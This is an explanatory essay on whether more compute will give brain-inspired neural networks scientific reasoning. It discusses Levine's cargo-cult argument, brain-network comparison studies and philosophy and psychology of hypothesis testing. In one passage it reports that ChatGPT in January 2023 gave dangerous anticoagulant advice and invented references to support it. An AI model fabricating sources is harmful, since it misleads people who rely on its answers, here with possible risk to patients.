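# Whether more computing power will give brain-inspired neural networks scientific reasoning

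## The question, the argument and the basic terms

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples and are loosely modeled on the networks of nerve cells in the brain. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems, including chatbots, run on them. For about a decade, developers have improved these systems largely by using more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether continuing to do so can lead to machines that reason as scientists do.

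In *Cargo Cult AI*, the physicist Edlyn Levine doubts that more computing power will give brain-inspired neural networks scientific reasoning. The magazine ACM Queue published her essay in 2023, and Communications of the ACM reprinted it that September. Levine grants that programs such as ChatGPT behave in many ways that look intelligent, but she thinks they lack the rigour of scientific inquiry, above all the ability to ask and answer "why" and "how" questions.

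Her title comes from *Cargo Cult Science*, a speech the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) gave to the graduating class at Caltech. He described South Sea islanders who had seen aircraft land with goods during the war and wanted it to happen again. They laid out runways, lit fires along the sides, and had a man sit in a wooden hut with pieces of wood on his head for headphones and bamboo sticks for antennas. Feynman said the form was perfect, but no airplanes landed.

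Feynman aimed the story at research that copies the outward forms of science, and his examples came mostly from psychology and education. He thought such research lacked a kind of honesty, in which a scientist reports everything that might make an experiment invalid, including other causes that could explain the result. Levine instead uses the story to warn against mistaking a correlation for a cause. The islanders saw landing strips and planes together and concluded that the strips brought the planes, when the war did. She thinks that neural networks, which are very good at finding correlations, will lead people into the same mistake.

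### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. It then passes the result to units in the next layer. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Nobody decides by hand what each layer should detect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

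Training sets a network's weights. The training program compares the network's output for an example with the right answer, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Engineers call the calculation backpropagation. In a simple network with one weight, *w*, the output might be *w* times the input. If *w* starts at 1, an input of 2 gives an output of 2. If the right answer is 6, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* slightly reduces the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises *w* to 1.8, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3 and the error closer to zero. A large model repeats this process with billions of weights and a vast number of examples.

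The first and longest stage of training a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT, is next-word prediction. Each example is a stretch of existing text, and the right answer is the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible token. If the correct token's probability is *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Because the next token is already in the text, nobody has to label the examples, and developers can use trillions of them. To generate text, a program picks a probable token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

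Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward instead of by having it imitate examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model receives a problem and may take thousands of steps to produce a solution. The training program then uses a single grade for the solution as the signal for every step. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the grade; elsewhere it often comes from people's preferences. This is how developers usually make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

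Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A developer can use more of it to train a bigger network, to train on more data, or to let a finished model work longer on each question. For years, gains in capability came mostly from larger models with more data and compute in the first stage of training. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra compute when the model is used. "Scaling alone" means using more compute on the same kind of model with the same training method, without adding new methods.

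The last term, out-of-distribution, describes cases that differ in kind from those in the training data. Levine gives the example of a network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It performed significantly worse on images from other hospitals, whose X-ray machines left different artefacts. The network had also learned to associate the disease with an unrelated metal token that staff placed on patients before the X-ray.

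The one-weight network can fail in the same way even when nothing is wrong with its training. Its only example had input 2 and answer 6, and it learned to multiply the input by three. Suppose the true rule is "the square of the input, plus two". The network is then right at 2, but at 10 it outputs 30 when the correct answer is 102. A million more training steps on the same example would bring *w* closer to 3 but would not correct the error at 10. Adding units would not help either, because countless curves pass through a single point. A person with only that example could not find the true rule by thinking harder, and would have to measure the answer at a second input. It is much harder to say which cases are out-of-distribution for a language model, because its training text covers so much and developers disclose little about it.

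### The argument against scaling

Levine's argument has four premises and a conclusion. The numbered steps are a reconstruction, since she writes in continuous prose.

1. Resemblance to the brain does not by itself bring the brain's abilities.
2. Neural networks fit patterns in data, so their predictions hold only where the training data reach.
3. Scientific reasoning needs general laws, causes and tested hypotheses.
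4. More compute improves the fit without changing its kind.

Conclusion: scaling alone will not yield scientific reasoning.

Premise 1 is the furthest from Levine's text. Her cargo-cult image, a perfect copy of an airfield that brings no planes, suggests it, but she never states it as a claim about brains and networks. Premises 2 to 4 support the conclusion without it. Premise 1 is useful against the argument that, because the brain is a network of neurons and brains do science, a large enough artificial network will do science too. It does not rule out thinking machines, and Levine does not want to, since she takes the brain's existence as proof that matter can be arranged into something as intelligent as a person.

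Levine states premise 2 almost without reservation. She writes that a network will not accurately predict a scenario that differs enough from everything in its training data, so one trained on Tycho Brahe's records of the planets could not be applied to another planetary system. Premise 3 rests on a contrast with physics, where a good theory holds across a whole domain and describes the process that generates the data. Scientists reach such theories by asking why, reasoning from first principles and devising experiments, and Levine finds that the AI of her day does none of these things.

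She offers less support for premise 4. She asks how much more the approach can improve, and argues that even a network fed all the data in the universe would fall short, partly because of chance and chaos. The OECD essay *Artificial intelligence in scientific discovery* argues more bluntly that ever more powerful statistical computation cannot by itself solve the problem of generalisation, however much data there is. But its evidence is old. It relies on early tests in which GPT-3 did sums with two- and three-digit numbers, and it treats ChatGPT as a giant lookup table.

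Levine also objects that scaling is wasteful, a point the numbered version leaves out. A child may hear 45 million words by the age of five. Google trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on 3.3 billion tokens and passed over them more than 40 times. Levine puts the ratio at about 3,000, counting every repeated pass, but it is about 73 if each token is counted once. Either way, the network needed far more language than the child, which makes scaling wasteful but doesn't show that it cannot work.

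Defenders of scaling dispute premises 2 and 4 together, because they deny that a model can fit the data well without grasping what lies behind them. In an earlier interview with Patel, in 2023, Sutskever argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, which includes people and the world they write about. For example, a model that has only learned which words tend to follow which will predict the last line of a worked physics problem badly, unless the same problem was in its training data, whereas a model that can carry out the calculation will predict it well. Training favours whatever lowers the error, so it should favour the calculation, and a bigger model has room for more such procedures. Sutskever also suggested that a good enough predictor could work out what a person wiser than anyone in its data would do. Much depends on what counts as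 "good enough", since a model might keep lowering its error for a long time through shortcuts that fail outside the data, as the X-ray network did. Sutskever thought it quite likely that this exact approach would not be the final form of a generally intelligent machine.

### What counts as a new method

Levine expects that language models will never be scientific "unless new algorithmic paradigms are developed", but she allows that a sufficiently large neural network may yet mimic most of what the human brain can do. New algorithms would still be needed for abstract reasoning, hypothesis testing and counterfactual logic, which means working out what would have happened under other conditions. It is hard to tell how much they would have to add, because Levine also says that the brain does not think scientifically by nature and has to be taught. If a network could mimic most of what a brain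 does, including the way a student learns from a teacher, there might not be much left for a new paradigm to provide.

The answer depends on what counts as new. Reasoning models are hard to classify because they use the same kinds of units, weights and backpropagation as earlier language models, but their training signal comes from graded attempts at problems as well as from existing text.

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, regarded the change as a real break. The prize's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are meant to test how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that the GPT series took four years to improve from 0% on these puzzles with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, after training on the puzzles in the public set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* states that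 more compute on GPT-4 would not have produced such results and that further progress depends on new ideas. Speaking to Patel in 2025, Sutskever doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, but he found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether a whole new way of training should still be called scaling.

Levine seems to use "paradigm" broadly. She treats the multilayer neural network as the dominant paradigm, with its essential ideas in place by the 1980s, and counts the networks behind current language models as a continuation of it. By that standard, a language model with reinforcement learning added still belongs to the old paradigm, and if such a model reasoned scientifically, she would be wrong. The conclusion that scaling alone is not enough would still hold, because the developers had added a method. For the same reason, the o3 result is poor evidence that compute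 suffices by itself. Critics who credit every advance to new methods can keep the conclusion about scaling, but they can no longer use it to predict what neural networks will be unable to do.

Levine wrote the essay when GPT-4 was the newest notable model, so her claims about the abilities of "today's" models describe systems more than three years old. Only tests on later models can show whether those claims still hold. Her example of a chatbot's failure dates from January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, when ChatGPT answered a question about giving anticoagulants to patients with giant hemangiomas (large benign tumours of blood vessels). The answer contradicted clinical practice in a way that could have killed a patient, and ChatGPT invented references to support it. Levine's points about the limits of data do not depend on the model in the same way, because if two rules fit a set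 of observations equally well, no model can learn from those observations alone which one is true.

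## What resemblance to the brain does and does not show

According to premise 1, resembling the brain does not by itself give a machine the brain's abilities. Cronin (2014) observed in *It works like the brain. So?* that a system can be like the brain in many ways, few of which will matter. A neural network may have similar parts (simple connected units), learn in a similar way, or function similarly, so that the same task produces similar activity in the network and the brain.

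### Parts and learning rules

Artificial neural networks go back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell, or neuron, as a logic device that is either on or off. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" because nervous systems are not wired that way. His example is a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs. It fires faster the more the maggot's body stretches, so it signals an amount as well as a yes or no. This objection applies less to current networks, whose units also pass on graded numbers.

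Quanta Magazine reports that a modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron, so comparing a network's unit count with the brain's 86 billion neurons means little. The brain also releases neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely and help it adapt to new situations over seconds to minutes, and artificial networks have no obvious place for them. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls the transformer, the design behind current language models, un-brain-like because it has no internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

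It is unclear how much of this matters for reasoning. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta that networks cannot reason as a brain does and that biological detail would help greatly. His group has preliminary evidence that networks learn better when their units fire at different rates, but that does not test his claim about reasoning.

The learning rules differ as well. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger with use and weaker without it. In its simplest form, his rule changes a weight in proportion to the activity on one side of the connection times the activity on the other. The one-weight network, with an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, shows how far this is from backpropagation. Once *w* reaches 3, the output is correct and the slope of the error is 2 × (6 − 6) × 2 = 0,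 so backpropagation stops changing the weight. Hebb's product is then 2 × 6 = 12, so his rule would keep raising the weight and make the output wrong.

In a network with many layers, backpropagation also has to calculate how changing one weight would affect the error at the output. That effect depends on the weights in between. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, has no direct access to this information, only to the activity of the two cells and whatever chemical signals reach it. Brains clearly do more than follow Hebb's basic rule, since people learn from their mistakes. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, describes a brain with several modules, including the cortex and the cerebellum, each with its own learning rules. Developers of language models instead train one uniform network from end to end. Ganguli thinks this requires a great deal of extra data, but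 needing more data does not mean the network cannot reason.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the dispute over it

In two essays from 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the idea that a neural network should be intelligent because it resembles the brain. He wrote that two things that share one property need not share another. An alchemist who glazes lead yellow to match gold still has lead. Earthworms also have neurons, so having neurons is no reason to expect a human mind.

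Yudkowsky wanted explanations of a design that would still work if nobody had ever seen the thing it imitates. A chip designer can show that the chip's transistors carry out addition, and could do so even if the abacus had never existed. He applied the same standard to arguments from computing power. Suppose someone estimates how many signals the brain's synapses pass each second, buys a computer that performs as many operations, and expects it to be intelligent. Yudkowsky would ask how they could have arrived at their figure, say 10^17 operations per second, without pointing to a brain. If they can't answer, they haven't explained what those operations are supposed to achieve.

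He also claimed more than this logic required. He thought a neural network was about as likely to start thinking as a computer shaped like a person was to start walking, unless the network resembled a human brain as closely as one human brain resembles another. Neural networks have since learned to write, program and solve hard mathematical problems without being nearly that similar to a brain.

Readers of the essays have argued ever since about whether this refutes him. His critics say he dismissed an approach that worked and was wrong to think engineers would first need a theory of intelligence. They point to the Montgolfier brothers, whose hot-air balloon flew even though they wrongly believed that smoke lifted it. They also dispute his example of the Wright brothers' aircraft, which he said owed nothing to its likeness to birds. The Wrights steered by warping the wings, which one critic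 says they copied from birds.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was criticising an inference and never ruled out that networks would work. They argue that networks succeeded for reasons that have little to do with the brain. Learning to predict a huge amount of human-written text gave the networks abilities that were useful for many other tasks. A network the size of GPT-4 trained only to play chess would resemble a brain just as much but have none of those other abilities.

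The chess example seems decisive against inferring ability from resemblance. The likeness of parts is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in ability. But the critics are right about the forecast, because anyone who relied on the essays in 2008 would have expected far less from neural networks than they have achieved. Premise 1 needs only the point about inference. It allows that the brain may be a source of ideas worth trying, and a detailed likeness that extends to causes is better evidence than a superficial one.

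### The brain as an existence proof

Defenders of neural networks have a better argument from the brain, which doesn't require the networks to resemble it. Brains are physical systems that learn, and some of them do science, so a physical system that learns can do science. Levine accepts this, as does anyone who thinks human reasoning depends only on physics.

The argument proves only that a scientific machine is possible. Defenders of scaling also need to show that some setting of the weights would make a network of the current design reason scientifically, and that training on the available data would find this setting. The brain's existence shows neither. The argument would apply better to a machine that copied the brain more closely. Yudkowsky himself accepted that a mechanical duplicate of a human brain would work, since a copy that is faithful in every relevant respect has to do what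 the original does, but current networks are far from being such copies.

The brain's history is another reason for caution. Natural selection shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and people still need teaching before they think scientifically. The brain proves that evolution and teaching together can produce scientific reasoning. Training on text is a different process and may produce different abilities.

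### How researchers compare activity in brains and networks

Despite the differences in parts and learning rules, a trained network might still come to process a picture or a sentence much as a brain does. To test this, researchers present the same items to a model and to a person or animal whose brain activity they record. They then fit a weighted sum of the model's activations (the outputs of its units) to predict each recording. The score is the correlation between predictions and recordings on items left out of the fitting.

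Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, applied this method to the brain areas that recognise objects. For the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream, they used 2,560 images and recordings from 168 electrodes in primates. They fitted the formula on 90% of the images, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. They also scored behaviour, using 240 other images to check whether a model confuses the same objects that primates do.

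A model can score well for uninteresting reasons. The formula may combine the model's units in whatever way predicts best, so a high score shows that the model contains information about the brain's responses, but not whether the two compute alike. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found in *From Language to Cognition* that language models with random, untrained weights still reach about half the score of trained ones, partly because they combine information from several words. Even averaging the words did better than using only the last one, although an average is not a theory of language.

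How closely a model appears to resemble the brain also depends on the test. One common measure, centered kernel alignment, gave random strings of tokens about the same score as real sentences. The method with the fitted formula did distinguish the two, but trained models' scores fell by half when AlKhamissi and colleagues tested them on new topics instead of new sentences from topics already used for fitting.

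### Whether more compute makes vision networks more brain-like

Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 vision models of different designs and sizes, on different amounts of data, and fitted curves to the scores. If *C* is the number of training operations divided by 10^13, their curves are:

- match with brain recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^−0.16
- match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^−0.06

Both scores have a maximum of 1. For a training run of 10^19 operations, *C* is a million, and the formulas give 0.42 for recordings and 0.39 for behaviour. With a thousand times more compute, they give 0.46 for recordings and 0.60 for behaviour. Under these formulas, the score for recordings can never pass 0.48, but the score for behaviour keeps rising slowly towards 1 and would reach 0.9 at about 10^32 operations. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the formulas may not hold outside the range they tested.

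The ceiling on the match with recordings also appeared when the models learned from images without labels, so it did not depend on one way of training. More data helped more than bigger models did. For the best overall score, ten times the compute should be used to train a network twice the size on about five times as much data.

In *AI and the Human Brain*, Hurt reports the view that the most biologically inspired models perform best, and that this is no coincidence. The results from the 600 models only partly support this view. When data were scarce, convolutional networks, whose design goes back to research on the visual cortex of cats, resembled the brain more than transformers did. Some of them scored well even before training. With enough data, however, the different designs reached similar scores.

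In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared how well models recognised objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with how well they predicted recordings from the inferotemporal cortex. Other researchers had built the models over about a decade. The two measures rose together until models reached about 70% accuracy and accounted for roughly half the variation in the recordings. Beyond that, more accurate models predicted the recordings worse. EVA-02, a 2023 model that recognises the objects better than people do, predicted the recordings only as well as a small model from 2019.

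Linsley and colleagues think that the more accurate models have learned to rely on different features from those people use. They asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that helped most in recognising an object, and worked out which pixels most affected each model's decision. Agreement between the two fell steeply among the most accurate models, which used background textures and even labels in the picture. This can be consistent with the rising behavioural scores, because a model may mix up the same objects as a primate while relying on other parts of the image. When the group trained models to use the features people use, the match with the brain improved. But that is an added training method, so it doesn't help the case for scaling alone.

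Together, the two studies count against the expectation that larger networks will become intelligent by becoming more like brains. They also count against critics' expectation that networks will fail because they are unlike brains, since the networks kept getting better at the task after they had stopped becoming more brain-like.

### Language and reasoning

Language models offer a closer test, because they are the networks people credit with reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues studied eight models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. At 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens, they compared each model with recordings from the brain's language network, a set of mostly left-sided regions that respond strongly to sentences. The match stayed at its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, climbed steeply, peaked at about 8 billion and then levelled off. Models of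 very different sizes followed almost the same path. When the researchers compared the same number of units in each model, size did not reliably predict the match.

The match rose as the models got better at grammar. It followed their world knowledge and commonsense reasoning less closely, which kept improving long after the match had levelled off. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the difference between how well a model predicts activity in the left and right halves of the brain. This difference emerged between 5 billion and 13 billion training tokens, as the model began to write well-formed prose. The model's scores on school mathematics showed no corresponding change.

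Resemblance to the brain does seem to be connected with language ability. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to lose their match with brain recordings while keeping their ability to model text, and compared them with models whose training preserved the match. The models that lost the match did worse on linguistic tasks across several combinations of model and dataset. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it concerns language rather than scientific reasoning.

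The brain largely separates language from thought. People with brain damage confined to language areas lose the ability to use language but can still do mathematics and reason generally, as AlKhamissi and colleagues note. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, find at least some correspondence between language models and the brain's language network, though they don't claim a one-to-one match. Even a perfect match with that network would be little evidence of whether a model can test a hypothesis.

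A few researchers have looked in language models for counterparts to the brain regions that do the reasoning. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute, Bosselut and Schrimpf first identified the units in language models that respond most to language. Disabling these units, just 1% of the total, disrupted next-word prediction. They then disabled units that behave like the brain's multiple demand network, a set of regions active in many kinds of difficult thinking. This harmed mathematical reasoning in some models but not in others.

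The most striking claim of this kind comes from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a theory of how the brain handles conscious thought. In this theory, most processing is automatic, and a small set of representations enters a "global workspace" where a person can report them and reason with them deliberately. Gurnee and colleagues built a tool, the Jacobian lens, to look for something similar in language models. It measures how each internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Gurnee and colleagues found a set of such representations in the middle layers and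 argue that it works like a workspace.

If they are right, training has produced a resemblance to the brain that concerns reasoning, which the language scores did not measure. But Anthropic was studying its own model. It invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the report was still changing during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not an independent test. Having a workspace also does not show that a model can reason scientifically. Scientists presumably need one, but so does everyone else, and one of the examples in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is planning where to go shopping.

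### Differences in energy and data

Brains also use far less energy than networks to learn. Ganguli estimates that the brain uses 20 watts and that training a large language model uses tens of megawatts, about a million times as much. The ratio is smaller for total energy, because a person learns for years. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. A training run at 20 megawatts for 100 days would use 48,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 14,000 times as much. Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that researchers disagree about what to compare, since the brain's training could also include hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

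Ganguli suspects that the energy gap between neural networks and the brain comes from digital hardware, which spends energy on making every step fast and reliable, while the brain uses slow and unreliable steps. If so, the gap limits how far developers can scale networks but has little to do with whether a network reasons.

The data gap matters more because it concerns how a learner gets from examples to abilities. Levine's ratio of 3,000 between BERT and a five-year-old child measures how much practice the network had, including repeated passes over the same text. Leaving out those passes gives a ratio of 73, which measures how much text the network saw. The smaller ratio is fairer for judging how much evidence a learner needs, though not perfectly fair, since nobody knows how often a child goes over the same sentence in memory.

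On either count, the gap has become much larger since BERT. According to Ganguli, developers now train language models on about ten trillion words, roughly 100,000 times as many as the 100 million a person encounters. He calculates that a person would need 240,000 years to read what such a model reads, which works out to about 114,000 words a day. Language models have improved enormously since BERT, but they are also trained on some 3,000 times as much text.

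A child also learns from seeing, touching and moving, which a word count doesn't measure. Ganguli doubts that this experience explains the whole gap. He finds it hard to see how looking at more scenes and objects could have given people the reasoning that took them from Newton to Einstein in about ten generations. Evolution may explain some of the rest, since it shaped the brain before the child heard any words, but nobody has a good way to express its contribution as a number of words.

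So the gap is good evidence that people learn differently from language models, but weak evidence about what the models can eventually learn. A slow learner may still learn the same things if it has enough material and the material contains what it needs. Ganguli points to a difference in how children get their data. Pretraining resembles giving a child random sentences from the internet and telling them each time which word comes next. Children instead get lessons in a sensible order, do experiments, and choose what to look at next, so they can get the second measurement that the one-weight network lacked. Ganguli wants developers to build this active learning into AI, along with better teaching, which would count as a new method rather than scaling alone.

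## What scientific reasoning consists of

Choosing what to look at next is only one part of science. Premise 3 also requires general laws, causes and tested hypotheses, and it is hard to say whether a machine meets that standard without knowing what it would have to do. Philosophers have divided scientific reasoning into kinds of inference, and psychologists have studied where people go wrong when they try to make small discoveries.

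### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided inference into deduction, induction and abduction. The discovery of Neptune can illustrate all three.

In a deduction, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers knew of seven planets. They could use Newton's law of gravitation, and the assumption that there were no other planets, to deduce the path Uranus should follow. Uranus did not follow it, so at least one of the premises had to be false.

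Induction relies only on how often something has happened. An astronomer who had seen Uranus stray from its calculated path year after year could infer that it would stray again the next year. Past observations make this likely but don't guarantee it, and they don't explain why it happens.

Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, starts from a fact and arrives at something that would explain it. For example, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The theory might have been wrong, but it had succeeded for so long that this seemed a poor explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unknown eighth planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the predicted place.

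Peirce thought that scientists use abduction to form a hypothesis, deduction to work out what else would be true if the hypothesis were, and induction to judge the hypothesis by how many of those consequences hold up. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to break down the introductions of 70 research papers into inferences of these three kinds, and the best model got only 41.4% of its steps right. But the task required laying out other people's arguments in a strict format, which many scientists might also do badly.

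Peirce summarised abduction in three steps. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. *Peirce on Abduction*, a supplement to the encyclopedia entry, describes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that A already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began. The formula can justify taking the hypothesis of an eighth planet seriously, but it doesn't explain how to come up with that hypothesis.

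Another philosopher, Bas van Fraassen, pointed out that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be "the best of a bad lot". Leverrier, for example, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which astronomers looked for and never found. Physicists now explain the oddity with Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody had conceived in Leverrier's lifetime.

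### Searching for hypotheses and for experiments

In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar studied how people come up with hypotheses. They taught 20 adults to use an electronic device and then asked them to work out what an unfamiliar function did. Some participants searched their memory for a rule that might fit, while others generalised from the results of earlier experiments. In a second study, Klahr and Dunbar asked people to suggest hypotheses before they could experiment. Participants who failed to think of the correct rule at that stage found it only by generalising from experimental results.

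Klahr and Dunbar concluded that discovery consists of two linked searches, one through possible hypotheses and the other through possible experiments. A hypothesis suggests which experiment to run, and the result suggests which hypothesis to consider next. Both searches would be hopeless if people had to try everything, but Klahr notes that they narrow the options using what they already know and a few rules of thumb. A network that learns from a fixed collection of data does not search for experiments, because people have already chosen them.

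In *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, Christian Schunn and Klahr added two more searches. Scientists may also have to look for new terms to describe their data and for new kinds of experimental procedure. Adams and Leverrier needed neither search, since they already had the concept of a planet and astronomers already had telescopes, but Einstein did need new concepts.

While the psychologists described what people do, the philosopher Karl Popper was concerned with what they ought to do. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he argued that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations, and that scientists should test it where it could fail. His reason was a difference in logic between supporting a law and refuting it. However many planets obeyed Newton's law, an exception would still be possible, but one genuine exception would show that the law was false.

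It can be hard to tell whether an exception is genuine. The orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory, and a scientist who applied Popper's rule too simply would have abandoned the theory. Adams and Leverrier instead gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their choice was still risky in Popper's sense, because astronomers could look for an eighth planet where it was predicted and find nothing. Sometimes the observation itself is wrong. *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 2000) quotes Francis Crick's recollection that James Watson, his collaborator on the structure of DNA, thought no good model ever accounted for all the facts, since some of the data were bound to be misleading or wrong. So a machine that dropped every hypothesis at the first bad result would be reasoning badly too.

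### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, the psychologist Peter Wason (1960) used a number puzzle to study hypothesis testing. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and after each set he told them whether it followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

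Suppose a student is considering two hypotheses:

- A: each number is two more than the last
- B: any rising numbers

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the student should assign to A after a result:

P(A after the result) = P(A) × P(result if A) / [P(A) × P(result if A) + P(B) × P(result if B)]

Here P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities before the test, and P(result if A) is the probability of getting that result if A is true. Let P(A) and P(B) both be 0.5. If the student tries 6-8-10, the answer is certain to be yes under either hypothesis. The new probability of A is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5, the same as before. A student who started 90% sure of A would still be 90% sure.

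If the student tries 1-2-3, A predicts a no and B predicts a yes. The probability of A becomes (0.5 × 0) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The experiment is discriminating because the hypotheses predict different outcomes. Trying 6-4-2 would not distinguish them, even though it breaks the pattern, because both predict a no.

Results in real science are less reliable, but the same reasoning applies. If Wason had answered wrongly one time in ten, a yes to 1-2-3 would lower the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.1, and a second, independent yes would lower it to about 0.01. A hundred answers about 6-8-10 alone would leave the probability of A at 0.5.

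A yes to 6-8-10 still feels like progress. One of Wason's students announced the rule "numbers which add up to twelve". If we call this hypothesis C and give all three hypotheses a probability of one third, a yes to 6-8-10 rules out C and raises A and B to one half each. A student who has never thought of B will notice only that A has become more probable.

Wason's rule was B. Only six of the 29 students got it right the first time. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The six who were right had tried eight sets of numbers on average, while those whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four. More of the sets tried by the six also conflicted with the ideas they were testing.

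Students also found it hard to give up a refuted rule. After Wason told them a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule just over half the time. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a mistake in its wording.

Klayman and Ha defended the students' strategy in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). People tend to test cases that they expect to fit their hypothesis. This misled the students because Wason's rule was broader than their guesses. Every set that goes up by two is also a rising set, so such tests could never refute A. If the rule had been "three even numbers", trying 1-3-5 would have refuted A. If it had been "consecutive even numbers", only sets that fitted A could have refuted it. The habit is often sensible, and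 a person who doesn't know the rule can't tell in advance whether it will work.

Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task that people found much easier. The experimenters called rising sets "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Participants tried even fewer sets that they expected not to fit than in the original version, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each. Having a second hypothesis in mind had the same effect that deliberately trying to refute the first would have had. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* likewise reports that most people in such studies fail to consider alternatives, although seeking refutation is not the only rational way to find the rule.

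### What scientists get from training and from each other

Wason's students were intelligent adults, yet most of them did not test their first ideas properly. He thought that scientific method could obviously be taught, but that people also need to be willing to look for evidence against their own beliefs. This fits Levine's view that the brain does not think scientifically by nature. However, one experiment with a number puzzle is limited evidence about working scientists, who have help that the students lacked. They can use instruments to observe things they otherwise could not, as they did with the telescope and Neptune. Colleagues who prefer a rival hypothesis have good reason to suggest tests that a scientist has overlooked, and journals and repeated experiments expose mistakes that a single researcher would miss.

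Comparing a language model working alone with science as a whole would be unfair, because an unaided person would also fail that comparison. A fairer test gives the model and the person the same instruments, the same information and the same chance to have their work criticized.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) that language models cannot help scientists decide what to take seriously. They say scientists make these decisions using tacit knowledge, which people have without being able to state it fully. Scientists acquire this knowledge mostly by talking within small groups of experts, but models learn from what people write down.

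Collins and Thorne's main example is a paper that Collins sent to a few of these physicists. It was written by a physics professor and looked professional, but it attacked the accepted way of detecting gravitational waves. The physicists decided not to follow it up because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations seemed inbred, and the style resembled that of old attacks on relativity. One of them said he knew this risked missing an unknown Einstein. A model might reach the same verdict by counting how often ideas appear in print, but Collins and Thorne reply that this method would rule out every radical new idea from the start.

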